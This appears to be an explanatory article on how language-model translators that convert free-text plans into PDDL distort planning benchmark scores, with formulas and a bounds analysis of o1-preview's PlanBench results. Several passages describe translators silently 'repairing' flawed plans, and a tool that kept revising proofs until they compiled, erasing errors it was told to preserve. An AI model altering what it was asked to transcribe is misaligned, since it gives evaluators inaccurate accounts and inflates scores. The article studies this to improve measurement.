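# Using a language model to translate free-text plans into formal plans: how it affects evaluation scores

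## From a free-text plan to a score

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers use planning problems to test large language models. In many of these tests, the model reads a problem in ordinary English and writes its plan in English too. A checking program cannot execute English, so some evaluators use a second language model to translate the plan into a formal language, and the program passes or fails the translation. The score therefore depends on both models, although evaluators report it as a measurement of the first.

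The *model under test* is the model whose planning ability the evaluation is meant to measure. The *translator* rewrites that model's text as a formal plan, and the *validator* is the program that checks it.

### What PDDL states

The usual formal language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott and colleagues developed it in 1998 for the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest between planning programs. A PDDL problem has two files, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The domain file lists the types of objects, the relationships that can hold between them, and the available actions. The task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal.

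Blocksworld is the toy domain that most of this literature uses. It has a table, some blocks, and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Take a problem with three blocks, in which C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The heart of its task file looks like this:

```
(:objects A B C)
(:init (on C A) (ontable A) (ontable B)
       (clear C) (clear B) (handempty))
(:goal (on A B))
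```

A block is clear if nothing sits on top of it. Any fact that the starting state leaves out counts as false, so A is not clear here.

Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. The common version of Blocksworld has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
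| pick-up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty |
| put-down x | hand holds x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | hand holds x |
| stack x y | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear |
| unstack x y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | hand holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

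Lifting a block off the table is therefore a different action from lifting it off another block. People usually describe both the same way in English.

A plan for the problem is:

```
(unstack C A)
(put-down C)
(pick-up A)
(stack A B)
```

### How a validator checks a plan

A validator starts from the initial state and executes the plan one action at a time. Write a state $s$ as the set of facts that hold in it, and give each action $a$ a set of preconditions $pre(a)$, a set $add(a)$ of facts it makes true and a set $del(a)$ of facts it makes false. Executing the $i$-th action turns the state $s_{i-1}$ into

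$$s_i = (s_{i-1} \setminus del(a_i)) \cup add(a_i).$$

In simple domains like Blocksworld, the plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is valid if $pre(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}$ at every step and the final state $s_n$ contains every fact in the goal. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) gives a slightly richer version of this definition in a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

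In the example, unstacking C is legal because C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty. The hand then holds C, and A is clear. Putting C down empties the hand, so all three preconditions for picking up A hold. B is still clear, so the hand can stack A on it. The plan passes because the final state contains the goal fact `(on A B)`. A plan with only `(pick-up A)` and `(stack A B)` would fail at the first step because C would still be on A.

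Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the standard validator for PDDL. They built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With further options, it reports which actions failed and which facts would have to change for them to succeed. For the two-action plan above, the advice would be to make `(clear A)` true.

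A program like this appeals to people who evaluate language models for two reasons. First, it can check more long plans than a human reader could. Corrêa and colleagues ran every model-written plan through VAL, using Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. Second, a validator accepts any plan that works. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for planning in language models, shows a sample problem where GPT-4 moved one block unnecessarily and needed six actions instead of the four in the reference plan. The validator passed GPT-4's plan, but comparing its text with the reference would have marked it wrong.

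VAL takes the domain, the problem and the formal plan as input, but not the English text, so its guarantee covers only the formal plan. If a translator outputs the four actions above, VAL will report a valid plan regardless of what the model under test wrote.

Even that guarantee has not always held. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could confuse distinct facts if their object names formed the same string when joined. For example, it counted a precondition about OA and OB as satisfied if the corresponding fact held of O and AOB. They used this bug to construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected a correct plan containing an action with no preconditions. These bugs are a smaller concern than the errors a translator can make. The wrong verdicts did not appear on the competition benchmarks, and neither bug can affect the example here, which has one-letter names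 and a precondition on every action.

### Why evaluators use a language model to translate

The older solution is a rule-based translator, a hand-written program that matches text against patterns. Valmeekam and colleagues use one in PlanBench. Their prompt includes a worked example with one action per line and a tag marking the end of the plan. The translator either matches each line against a template or takes the verb as the action and the nouns as its objects. If it cannot reasonably extract a plan, the answer counts as incorrect.

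This works as long as the model under test copies the format, but models don't always do so. One might write "set C aside" or "place C on the table" where the template has "put down C", or wrap the plan in a paragraph of explanation. A strict set of patterns then returns no formal plan (an *unparsed output*), and a model that planned correctly gets no credit. The programmer can add more patterns, but has to start again for each new domain.

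For this reason, Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023) use a language model as the translator in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*. Their software writes the translator's prompt from the PDDL domain, so nobody has to write rules for each domain. The method also doesn't depend on the order in which a sentence names its objects, which can differ from the order in the PDDL action. In their version of Logistics, a domain about delivering packages, the English description of driving a truck names the starting location, then the city, then the destination, while the PDDL action takes the starting location, then the destination, then the city. A language model can usually tell from the meaning of the sentence which object is which.

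A language model's flexibility makes translation errors harder to detect. The model nearly always produces some output, even for an unexpected sentence, and an evaluator can't tell from a plausible formal plan alone whether it matches the text. A pattern matcher usually returns no translation for such a sentence, and the evaluator can count these failures.

### What a translator can do to a plan

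Suppose the model under test faces the three-block problem and writes one of these answers:

- "Move C to the table. Then put A on B."
- "Put A on B."
- "Unstack C from A. Put down C. Pick up A. Stack A on B."

The explicit four-step answer leaves the least room for argument. A *faithful translation* is a formal plan that contains the actions the text states, mistakes included, and no others. Here it is the four-action plan already given, and it passes. But a translator can get even this text wrong:

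| What the translator does | Formal plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translates faithfully | unstack C A, put-down C, pick-up A, stack A B | Pass |
| Swaps two arguments | unstack C A, put-down C, pick-up A, stack B A | Fail: the hand holds A, not B |
| Drops a step | unstack C A, pick-up A, stack A B | Fail: the hand still holds C |
| Invents a step that undoes the work | unstack C A, put-down C, pick-up A, stack A B, unstack A B | Fail: A is no longer on B |
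| Invents a harmless step | unstack C A, put-down C, pick-up A, stack A B, pick-up C, put-down C | Pass |

Three of these errors turn a good plan into a failing one. Lifting C and putting it back at the end is just as unfaithful, but the goal still holds afterwards, so the verdict doesn't change. The number of translation errors can therefore differ from the number of wrong verdicts.

In practice, a translator may drop steps. Stein and colleagues' translator works line by line, and its Blocksworld prompt includes a worked example in which one sentence gives two instructions, to put down one object and then unstack another. The answer given in the example contains only the put-down. A translator that follows this pattern would turn "Put down C, then pick up A" into just `(put-down C)`.

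Longer answers are also harder to translate because they often include the model's reasoning as well as its final plan. An answer might begin "Pick up A and stack it on B", notice that C is in the way, and then give the correct four steps. If the translator extracts the abandoned draft, or joins it to the final plan, the result fails validation because the draft's first action is illegal. Parsers with hand-written rules can make the same mistake. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) describes a parser for grid-navigation answers that looks first for a labelled final sequence, then for lines of comma-separated actions. As a last resort, it extracts every move mentioned in the response, which would include any the model had discarded.

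### Repair

Suppose the model under test answers "Put A on B," without accounting for C. The natural translation is `(pick-up A)` followed by `(stack A B)`, which fails because A is not clear. A stricter translation might include only `(stack A B)`, because the text never mentions picking anything up. That fails too because the hand is empty, so the answer is correctly scored as a failure under either translation.

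The trouble is that a translator given the planning problem may notice that C is blocking A, add `(unstack C A)` and `(put-down C)` at the front, and return a valid plan. A translation that removes or corrects a mistake made by the model under test is called a *repair*. A repair doesn't have to add steps. If the model had written four steps but ended with "Stack B on A", a translator that output `(stack A B)` would also have repaired the plan.

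VAL's advice identifies what has to change for a failed plan to work, but Howey and colleagues point out that finding the actions to make that change is, in the worst case, equivalent to planning. They were working on operations planning for the Beagle 2 Mars lander, where a human planner welcomes help with a flawed plan, and they had VAL make the obvious repairs itself. If a translator makes such repairs in an evaluation, it does part of the task on which the model under test is supposed to be graded.

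A translator can repair a plan without being asked to. When no available action matches the text, Stein and colleagues instruct their translator to "choose one with a similar meaning if possible" and otherwise to keep the original. This is sensible for synonyms, since "set C aside" ought to become `(put-down C)`. It is riskier when the model under test has proposed something the domain does not allow, because the nearest legal action may mean something different from what the model proposed.

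There are two kinds of wrong verdict. A *false negative* is a plan that would pass under a faithful translation but fails because of the translator, like the four-step answer with its last two arguments swapped. A *false positive* is a plan that would fail under a faithful translation but passes because of the translator, like the repaired "Put A on B." False negatives lower a model's score, and false positives raise it. Both definitions use the faithful translation as the standard, regardless of what the model under test could have done or probably meant to do.

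### When the text has no single faithful translation

That standard is harder to apply to "Move C to the table. Then put A on B." Most people would call this a correct plan, but it has two instructions and the formal plan needs four actions. A word-for-word translation is `(put-down C)` and `(stack A B)`, which fails at the first step because the hand is not holding C. If the translator adds the lifting step that each instruction implies, the result is the correct four-action plan. Putting C on the table requires lifting it first, so adding these steps seems fair. But the text does not state them, and a strict evaluator could insist on the literal translation.

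The difficulty comes partly from how finely the domain divides a movement into actions. Kumar and Cohen's Blocksworld has three actions, each of which moves a block in one step: from one block to another, from a block to the table, or from the table to a block. "Move C to the table" and "put A on B" are each a single action there, so the same text translates almost word for word, with no change in the model's planning.

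Repair requires knowledge of the problem, and expansion sometimes does too, although it usually requires only the meaning of the words. For example, to expand "Move C to the table" in the four-action domain, the translator needs the information that C is on A to choose between `(unstack C A)` and `(pick-up C)`. So an evaluator cannot simply hide the starting state from the translator to prevent repairs, and a translator that has the state for legitimate reasons can also use it to detect that C blocks A.

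Vaguer wording makes it even harder to distinguish translating a plan from completing it. Suppose the model writes "Get C out of the way, then put A on B." Moving C to the table or onto B would clear A, but the plan passes only if C goes on the table, because putting it on B leaves no room for A. A translator that takes the goal into account will choose the table, and it is then unclear whether it has interpreted the plan or completed it. Evaluators who accept free text need a rule for such cases before they start scoring, because the validator will pass or fail whichever version it receives.

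## How translation errors change a measured score

If an evaluator uses a rule that gives every answer one faithful translation, two error rates are enough to calculate how much the translator changes the score.

### The measured score

Let $p$ be the share of plans that would pass if translated faithfully, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. The false negative rate $\beta$ is the share of these good plans that fail because of the translator, and the false positive rate $\alpha$ is the share of bad plans that pass because of it. If the evaluator scores unparsed output as a failure, $\beta$ includes the good plans lost that way.

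An answer can pass in two ways. Either it was good and survived translation, which happens to a share $p(1-\beta)$ of all answers, or it was bad and the translator let it through, which happens to a share $(1-p)\alpha$. The expected score is therefore

$$S = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha.$$

With $p = 0.60$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, 1,000 answers would contain 600 good plans and 400 bad ones. Of the good plans, 30 would wrongly fail and 570 would pass. Of the bad plans, 8 would wrongly pass. The measured score would be $(570 + 8)/1{,}000 = 0.578$.

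Epidemiologists have long used the same formula to relate the true frequency of a disease to the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also starts from it. A translator and validator together are also an imperfect test with a pass or fail result, so an evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $p$.

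Subtracting $p$ from $S$ gives the bias, $\alpha - (\alpha + \beta)p$. As Lee and colleagues point out, the bias is positive for weak models, negative for strong ones, and zero only at $p = \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is about 0.29 with the rates above. A model with $p = 0.90$ scores 4.3 points too low. A model that solves only 1% of the problems scores 2.9%, nearly three times its true rate. Even a small false positive rate therefore matters on a benchmark that almost every model fails.

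This kind of conversion can change a score substantially. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment with *extractors*, which pull a short final answer out of a longer response. The experiment used three simple pattern-matching extractors to score the same set of answers by the model Qwen3-8B to 1,319 school-level maths problems. The scores were 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%, a 36-point spread due entirely to the extractors.

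### Comparing two models

If the translator has the same error rates on models A and B, the difference between their scores is

$$S_A - S_B = (1 - \alpha - \beta)(p_A - p_B).$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, the factor is 0.93, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 9.3 points. The better model still scores higher as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives the same shrinkage for language-model graders.

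Unequal error rates can reverse the ranking of two models. For simplicity, this example uses $\alpha = 0$. Model A has $p = 0.80$ and $\beta = 0.02$, so it scores $0.80 \times 0.98 = 0.784$. Model B has $p = 0.82$, but the translator makes more errors on its answers, with $\beta = 0.08$, so it scores $0.82 \times 0.92 = 0.754$. B is two points better than A but scores three points lower. With A's error rate unchanged, any $\beta$ above 0.044 for B would put A ahead.

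Fiedler found that grading errors reversed the ranking of two models in real data. Two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. A grader model read each answer without its final letter and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Qwen appeared to lead by 12.7 points with one grader and 11.5 with another. The first grader rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. It also accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers from both models. Translating a plan is easier than this grading task, and people would probably notice a translator that made so many errors. But much smaller errors can reverse the ranking of models that are close in ability.

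Models with scores further apart usually stay in the same order. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), improving the answer extraction barely changed the ranking of models. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Why error rates differ between models

One reason translation errors can affect some models' scores more than others is wording. When a model writes "Unstack C from A", it uses the domain's own action names, so the translator has little to change. If another model writes "Move C to the table", the translator must infer which two actions it means, and must do so at every step. The second model may plan just as well, but its answers give the translator more chances to make a mistake.

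Models also differ in how closely they follow a requested format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their responses with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then scored the responses with both a rule-based extractor and a strong language-model grader, which agreed with human readers 97.5% of the time. On open-ended maths, the extractor scored Llama-3 70B 30.4 points lower than the grader did, but the smaller Llama-3 8B only 5.4 points lower. Nearly all of the larger model's loss came from responses that the extractor couldn't parse. On multiple-choice questions, the extractor ranked Qwen-3 32B about 18 places lower than the grader did, and Gemma-3 4B about six places higher.

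A language-model translator should recover many answers that a rule-based one misses, but it won't help every model equally. In *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), Llama-3 70B re-read every answer marked wrong after rule-based extraction. This recovered many more correct answers for a few models, especially DeepSeek's, because they were more likely to depart from the requested format. Re-reading only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but not lower it. It reduces $\beta$, but any new mistake adds to $\alpha$, though there were only a handful of such mistakes in this case.

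The false positive rate can also vary with the model being evaluated. If a model's bad plans tend to lack one obvious step, the translator can easily add it, but it is much less likely to fix a plan that is wrong throughout. These repairs may therefore inflate scores most for models whose plans nearly succeed.

### Plan length

Longer plans give a translator more opportunities to make a mistake. Suppose it translates each step correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, and any error makes the plan invalid. A valid plan of $n$ steps then remains valid after translation with probability $q^n$, so $\beta = 1 - q^n$.

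| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Suppose a model solves 90% of problems at every plan length, and the translator gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never turns an incorrect plan into a valid one. The model's measured score would be 86% at 10 steps, 74% at 40 and 33% at 200. This decline would look like a limit on the model's planning ability, but it would come entirely from translation errors.

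The same arithmetic lowers the expected score of a model that writes longer valid plans. If one model solves a problem in 40 steps and another needs 60, their plans have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.74 of being translated correctly. A validator that ignores plan quality would score the original plans equally, so the difference comes from translation.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that researchers have made a similar mistake by treating models' failures to carry out long tasks as failures of reasoning or planning. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and told them at each turn which word to look up and add to a running total. The task required no planning, but the best model in their main experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Reasoning models lasted much longer,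 and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps. Translating a plan is also a long mechanical task, and errors in it are even easier to mistake for planning failures because they happen in a different model from the one under test.

The table overstates the effect of translation errors in one respect, because some of them are harmless. If only half of the errors at 0.995 accuracy make a plan invalid, 61% of valid 200-step plans remain valid after translation, instead of 37%.

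### Are translation errors independent?

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law." The assumption is especially doubtful when a translator consistently mistranslates one kind of action. In Stein and colleagues' version of Logistics, for example, a translator that kept the English word order would get every truck-driving action wrong and might get everything else right.

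Suppose a model translates 100 valid plans of 200 steps each and makes 100 errors among the 20,000 steps, for a per-step accuracy of 0.995. If the errors fall at random, about 37 plans contain no errors and remain valid. If the errors are all in drive actions and occur in only five plans, 20 in each, then 95 plans remain valid. The per-step accuracy is the same, but in the second case most of the errors fall in plans that another error has already made invalid.

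Systematic translation errors do less damage than the table suggests when the affected action is rare. But if every plan in a domain needs that action, every plan fails. The evaluator might then conclude that the model can't plan deliveries, when in fact the translation put two arguments in the wrong order.

The error rate can also rise with length. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into Python code. A translator does something similar, although numbers provide fewer clues than sentences. About 40% of runs were perfect with 100 numbers, but none were with 300 or 500. The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, copied every 100-number list perfectly, so if its error rate were constant, nearly all of its 300-number lists should have been perfect too. Across all models, 45% of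 the 300-number outputs contained none of the numbers. Limits on output length may explain part of the decline.

Stronger models still had trouble copying text exactly in mid-2026. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on exact copying and on turning a comma-separated list into a Python list. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. The test strings deliberately contained repeated passages, and more repetition made copying harder. Wen and colleagues think the models find their place by looking for similar text nearby, which fails when several places look alike. The experiment did not test plan translation, but long plans can be similarly repetitive. For example, a Blocksworld plan may alternate between picking up and stacking for hundreds of steps, with only the block names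 changing.

Research on agents has found a similar pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, when a constant error rate would have predicted 33%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to correlated errors, since an agent tends to persist in a mistake once it has made one. But if the average error rate stays the same, correlation alone makes flawless runs more common, as the truck example shows. Success can fall faster than a constant error rate predicts only if the error rate itself increases.

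The same distinction applies to another finding by Sinha and colleagues, that models without intermediate reasoning made more mistakes when their earlier output already contained some. For a translator, this would hardly change the verdict, because the first serious error has already ruined the plan. But accuracy also declined over many turns when the earlier output was entirely correct, and that decline would matter.

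Difficulty can also vary within a plan. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long algorithmic puzzles clustered on a few hard steps. In a free-text plan, the hard steps might be the vaguely worded ones, so a short plan with three vague steps could be more likely to be mistranslated than a long plan with none. An evaluator therefore can't safely predict a translator's accuracy on long plans by raising its accuracy on short ones to the power of $n$.

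### Slips and repairs

Random translation errors mostly cause false negatives, because one wrong object or missing step is often enough to break a valid plan, while an error in translating an invalid plan usually leaves it invalid. An invalid plan can pass if the translator accidentally corrects its mistake, for example by swapping the arguments when the model mistakenly wrote "Stack B on A", but this is unlikely in a long plan.

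Repair has the opposite effect. It leaves good plans unchanged because they have no mistakes to fix, but it makes some bad plans pass, which raises $\alpha$.

The best measurements of this effect come from mathematics, where language models translate informal reasoning into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions and made an altered copy of each that was meant to be invalid. Eight systems translated both versions, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. The translator had introduced an error if the prover refuted its translation of a valid step, and had repaired an error if the prover proved its translation of an invalid step.

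Among the four models trained specially for this task, Goedel introduced the fewest errors into valid steps but made the most repairs on the three harder of the four datasets, so a low $\beta$ is not evidence of a low $\alpha$. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training a model to write provable statements teaches it to correct its input. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer repairs, which is encouraging for planning evaluations that use such models.

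Telling a model to preserve errors when it translates doesn't always work. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean and tells them where they went wrong. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that stopped the Lean code from compiling. The software kept revising the code until it compiled, which removed the error, even though the prompt told the model to preserve mistakes. An evaluator who sends a validator's error messages back to the translator and asks it to try again would create the same problem.

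Extractors can also repair errors in the responses they read. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) reports that smaller models in this role "often rely on their own knowledge to infer the correct answer" instead of reading it from the response. A more faithful translator can therefore lower a score. In *Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (2026), models with a better way to copy out their chosen answers also copied the wrong answers more faithfully, and those answers still failed. Choosing the translator that passes the most plans would favour one that repairs faulty plans.

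### When errors cancel, and why more test items don't help

False negatives and false positives cancel in the average when $p\beta = (1-p)\alpha$, where $p$ is the fraction of plans that are good, $\beta$ is the fraction of good plans that fail, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of bad plans that pass. For example, if $p = 0.60$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.075$, then out of 1,000 plans, 30 good ones fail and 30 bad ones pass. The measured score is exactly 0.60, but 60 verdicts are wrong. Anyone who reads the failed plans to find out where the model struggles, or compares scores on short and long problems, will be using data that includes those errors.

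The two kinds of error also cancel at only one value of $p$. With the same translator, a model with $p = 0.80$ would score 0.775 and a model with $p = 0.30$ would score 0.338. The condition for cancelling doesn't include the number of problems, so it doesn't depend on the size of the evaluation. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* nonetheless defends a rule-based extractor on the grounds that its two kinds of error "tend to cancel out" over a large evaluation.

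More problems do reduce sampling noise, the variation that comes from having tested one set of problems and not another. For a score $S$ on $n$ independent problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/n}$. The bias, $S - p$, doesn't depend on $n$. Return to the model with a true score of 0.60 and an expected measured score of 0.578:

| Problems | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
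| 100 | 0.049 | 0.481 to 0.675 | −0.022 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.535 to 0.621 | −0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.568 to 0.588 | −0.022 |

Testing more problems narrows the confidence interval around a measured score without moving it towards the true score. The interval is wide enough to include the true score with 100 problems, but too narrow to include it with 10,000. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead under the first grader was −17.3 to −7.9 points, although the true lead was +4.8. Translating each answer several times and averaging the verdicts doesn't remove the error either, because every repetition has the same expected error.

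## The o1 evaluation on PlanBench: what the published counts can show

An evaluator can measure a translator's error rates by comparing its output with the original text. A reader who has only the published scores can still put limits on these rates, because every correct plan that the translator made incorrect must be among the failures. A September 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 models on PlanBench is a useful case because it used a language model instead of PlanBench's usual rule-based translator, and the scores ranged from very high to very low.

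### PlanBench's rule-based translators

PlanBench has a separate translator for each domain. According to Valmeekam and colleagues' instructions, a programmer adds a domain by writing one sentence pattern per action, such as "move {} from {} to {}", and a dictionary of object names, in which block `a` might be "red block". The programmer then adds code for that domain to the scripts that translate PDDL into English and back.

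Valmeekam and colleagues also made obfuscated versions of their domains. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with unrelated words in place of the usual names. A clear block becomes a "province" object, and "on" becomes "craves". The actions change too:

| PDDL action in Blocksworld | Sentence in Blocksworld | Sentence in Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up | pick up the orange block | attack object c |
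| put-down | put down the blue block | succumb object b |
| stack | stack the orange block on top of the blue block | overcome object c from object b |
| unstack | unstack the blue block from on top of the orange block | feast object b from object c |

The two versions are the same problem to a planning program, but a language model can no longer rely on what it has learned about blocks. A randomized version uses meaningless strings as names, so stacking becomes `j4gv801gnu2it0yj`.

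A template works equally well on all three versions because it fills each slot by position. A language-model translator has fewer cues when the words stop making sense. For example, "from" in "overcome object c from object b" suggests that c comes off b, but the action puts c on b.

Logistics has six actions, with separate ones for loading, unloading and moving trucks and airplanes. Loading a package into a truck and loading it into an airplane share a verb, so the translator has to use the vehicle as well to identify the action.

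### GPT-4o-mini takes over

OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, meaning it generated a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answered. Within about a week of its release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on the 600 Blocksworld problems they had been giving to other models since 2022 (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024).

Earlier models had to write plans in the right format. But o1-preview did not always follow formatting instructions, so GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, translated its plans into PDDL. A short Python program then removed any stray symbols. The paper describes all of this in a footnote.

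The sample answers in the appendix show why a template would have struggled. Although its instructions were to give only the actions, o1-preview answered a four-step Blocksworld problem with a numbered list that had a justification under each step, then a second list that repeated the plan without the justifications. The samples for Mystery Blocksworld and the randomized version also contain the plan twice. A translator that copied both lists would produce eight actions, and the fifth would be illegal. In the Blocksworld sample, it would try to take the blue block off the orange one after the plan had already put orange on blue.

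Valmeekam and colleagues report no test of GPT-4o-mini in this role. They come closest to justifying its use with a general remark that language models are good at translating between equivalent representations, citing a 2021 paper about extracting plans from text with GPT-3. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a longer preprint released in October, repeats the footnote and discusses the results without giving an error rate for the translator. The abstract of the journal version, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), describes additions including the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and a comparison of methods at equal cost, but does not mention a translator test. The front page of the project's code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, does not mention one either, but it does give the location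 of the detailed result files. A Stanford catalogue also lists 11,076 PlanBench test items for which Valmeekam and colleagues have released prompts, recorded outputs and verdicts, so an outsider may be able to do the audit.

The change of translator complicates the comparison with earlier models. The best of them on Blocksworld, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 376 of the 600 problems, against 587 for o1-preview. Some of LLaMA's 224 failures could have been good plans in the wrong format, which GPT-4o-mini might have translated correctly. Some evidence against this is that LLaMA scored 376 with zero-shot prompts, which contain no worked example, but only 284 with one example, which should have made the format clearer. But Gemini 1 Pro's score rose from 3 to 68 when it got an example, so formatting may have lowered that model's score more.

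### What the counts bound

The table shows o1-preview's zero-shot results from the September and October papers. The last column gives the largest false negative rate consistent with each count if no bad plan passed.

| Problems | Passed | Failed | Largest possible β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 587 of 600 | 13 | 2.2% |
| Logistics | 188 of 200 | 12 | 6.0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 317 of 600 | 283 | 47.2% |
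| Randomized Mystery Logistics | 104 of 200 | 96 | 48.0% |
| Randomized Mystery Blocksworld | 224 of 600 | 376 | 62.7% |
| Long Blocksworld | 26 of 110 | 84 | 76.4% |

The o1 scores are now out of date. Gemini 3 Flash averages about 97% on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). Corrêa and colleagues found that frontier models now rival the best planning programs.

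To get the Blocksworld bound, let $x$ be the number of good plans that the translator ruined and $r$ the number of bad plans that it let through. Then o1-preview wrote $587 - r + x$ good plans, and

$$\beta = \frac{x}{587 - r + x}.$$

Every ruined plan counts as a failure, so $x$ can't exceed 13. If the translator repaired no plans, $r = 0$ and $\beta$ is at most $13/600$, or 2.2%. $\beta$ reaches that value only if o1-preview solved every problem and the translator caused all 13 failures.

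The bound hardly depends on the assumption about repair. If GPT-4o-mini had repaired 50 bad plans, the bound would rise only to $13/550$, or 2.4%. Chance matters a little more, because the 2.2% describes these 600 plans, and the translator could have a somewhat higher error rate on new plans of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval for 13 errors in 600 extends to 3.7%.

GPT-4o-mini therefore translated short Blocksworld plans well, though nobody seems to have checked this. The Logistics count also rules out some systematic errors. If the translator had always put one action's arguments in the wrong order, and this invalidated every plan containing that action, at most 12 of the 200 problems could have had correct plans that used it.

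A 2.2% error rate is still large enough to matter when two models' scores are close. The repository's leaderboard gives DeepSeek R1 99.1% on Blocksworld, 1.3 points more than o1-preview, or about eight plans. Translation errors could have caused as many as 13 of o1-preview's plans to be marked wrong.

On Mystery Blocksworld, the same reasoning is almost useless. Anywhere from none to all of the 283 failures could be good plans that GPT-4o-mini mistranslated. Based on the counts alone, the true share of good plans could be anywhere from 52.8% to 100%.

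I think a β near 47% is very unlikely, but the reasons come from outside the counts.

The underlying problems are the same as in Blocksworld, so the plans are just as short. In the sample answer, o1-preview ends with a list of four actions in the domain's own words, which leaves little to translate. When Valmeekam and colleagues put a worked example in the Mystery Blocksworld prompt, o1-preview's score fell from 317 to 247. If the translator had been mistranslating plans because of their format, an example of the right format should have raised the score.

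The randomized version is harder to judge because GPT-4o-mini had to copy 16-character strings, and one wrong character gives an action that doesn't exist in the domain. It is also unclear whether o1-preview's prompts were in PDDL or natural language. Valmeekam and colleagues write in the main text that they gave it full PDDL descriptions, but they label the sample prompt in the appendix as natural language, and the repository's leaderboard has the same label.

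### Could translation explain the fall on long problems?

The 110 long problems have 6 to 20 blocks, and their shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview's score fell from 97.8% to 23.63% on these problems. GPT-4o-mini's translation errors could in principle explain some of this fall, since they add up over a longer plan.

The Blocksworld bound gives a rough idea of how much. The shortest solutions to the 600 original problems take between 2 and 16 steps. Suppose, for illustration, that o1-preview's plans for them averaged eight steps, and that GPT-4o-mini had the same independent chance of error at every step. If 97.8% of eight-step plans survived translation, then the share of 30-step plans that survive is

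$$0.978^{30/8} \approx 0.92.$$

The translator would therefore ruin about 8% of correct long plans. To explain the whole fall in score, it would have to ruin 76% of them, which would take an error rate of about 4.7% per step. That is 17 times 0.27%, the highest rate consistent with the short-plan results.

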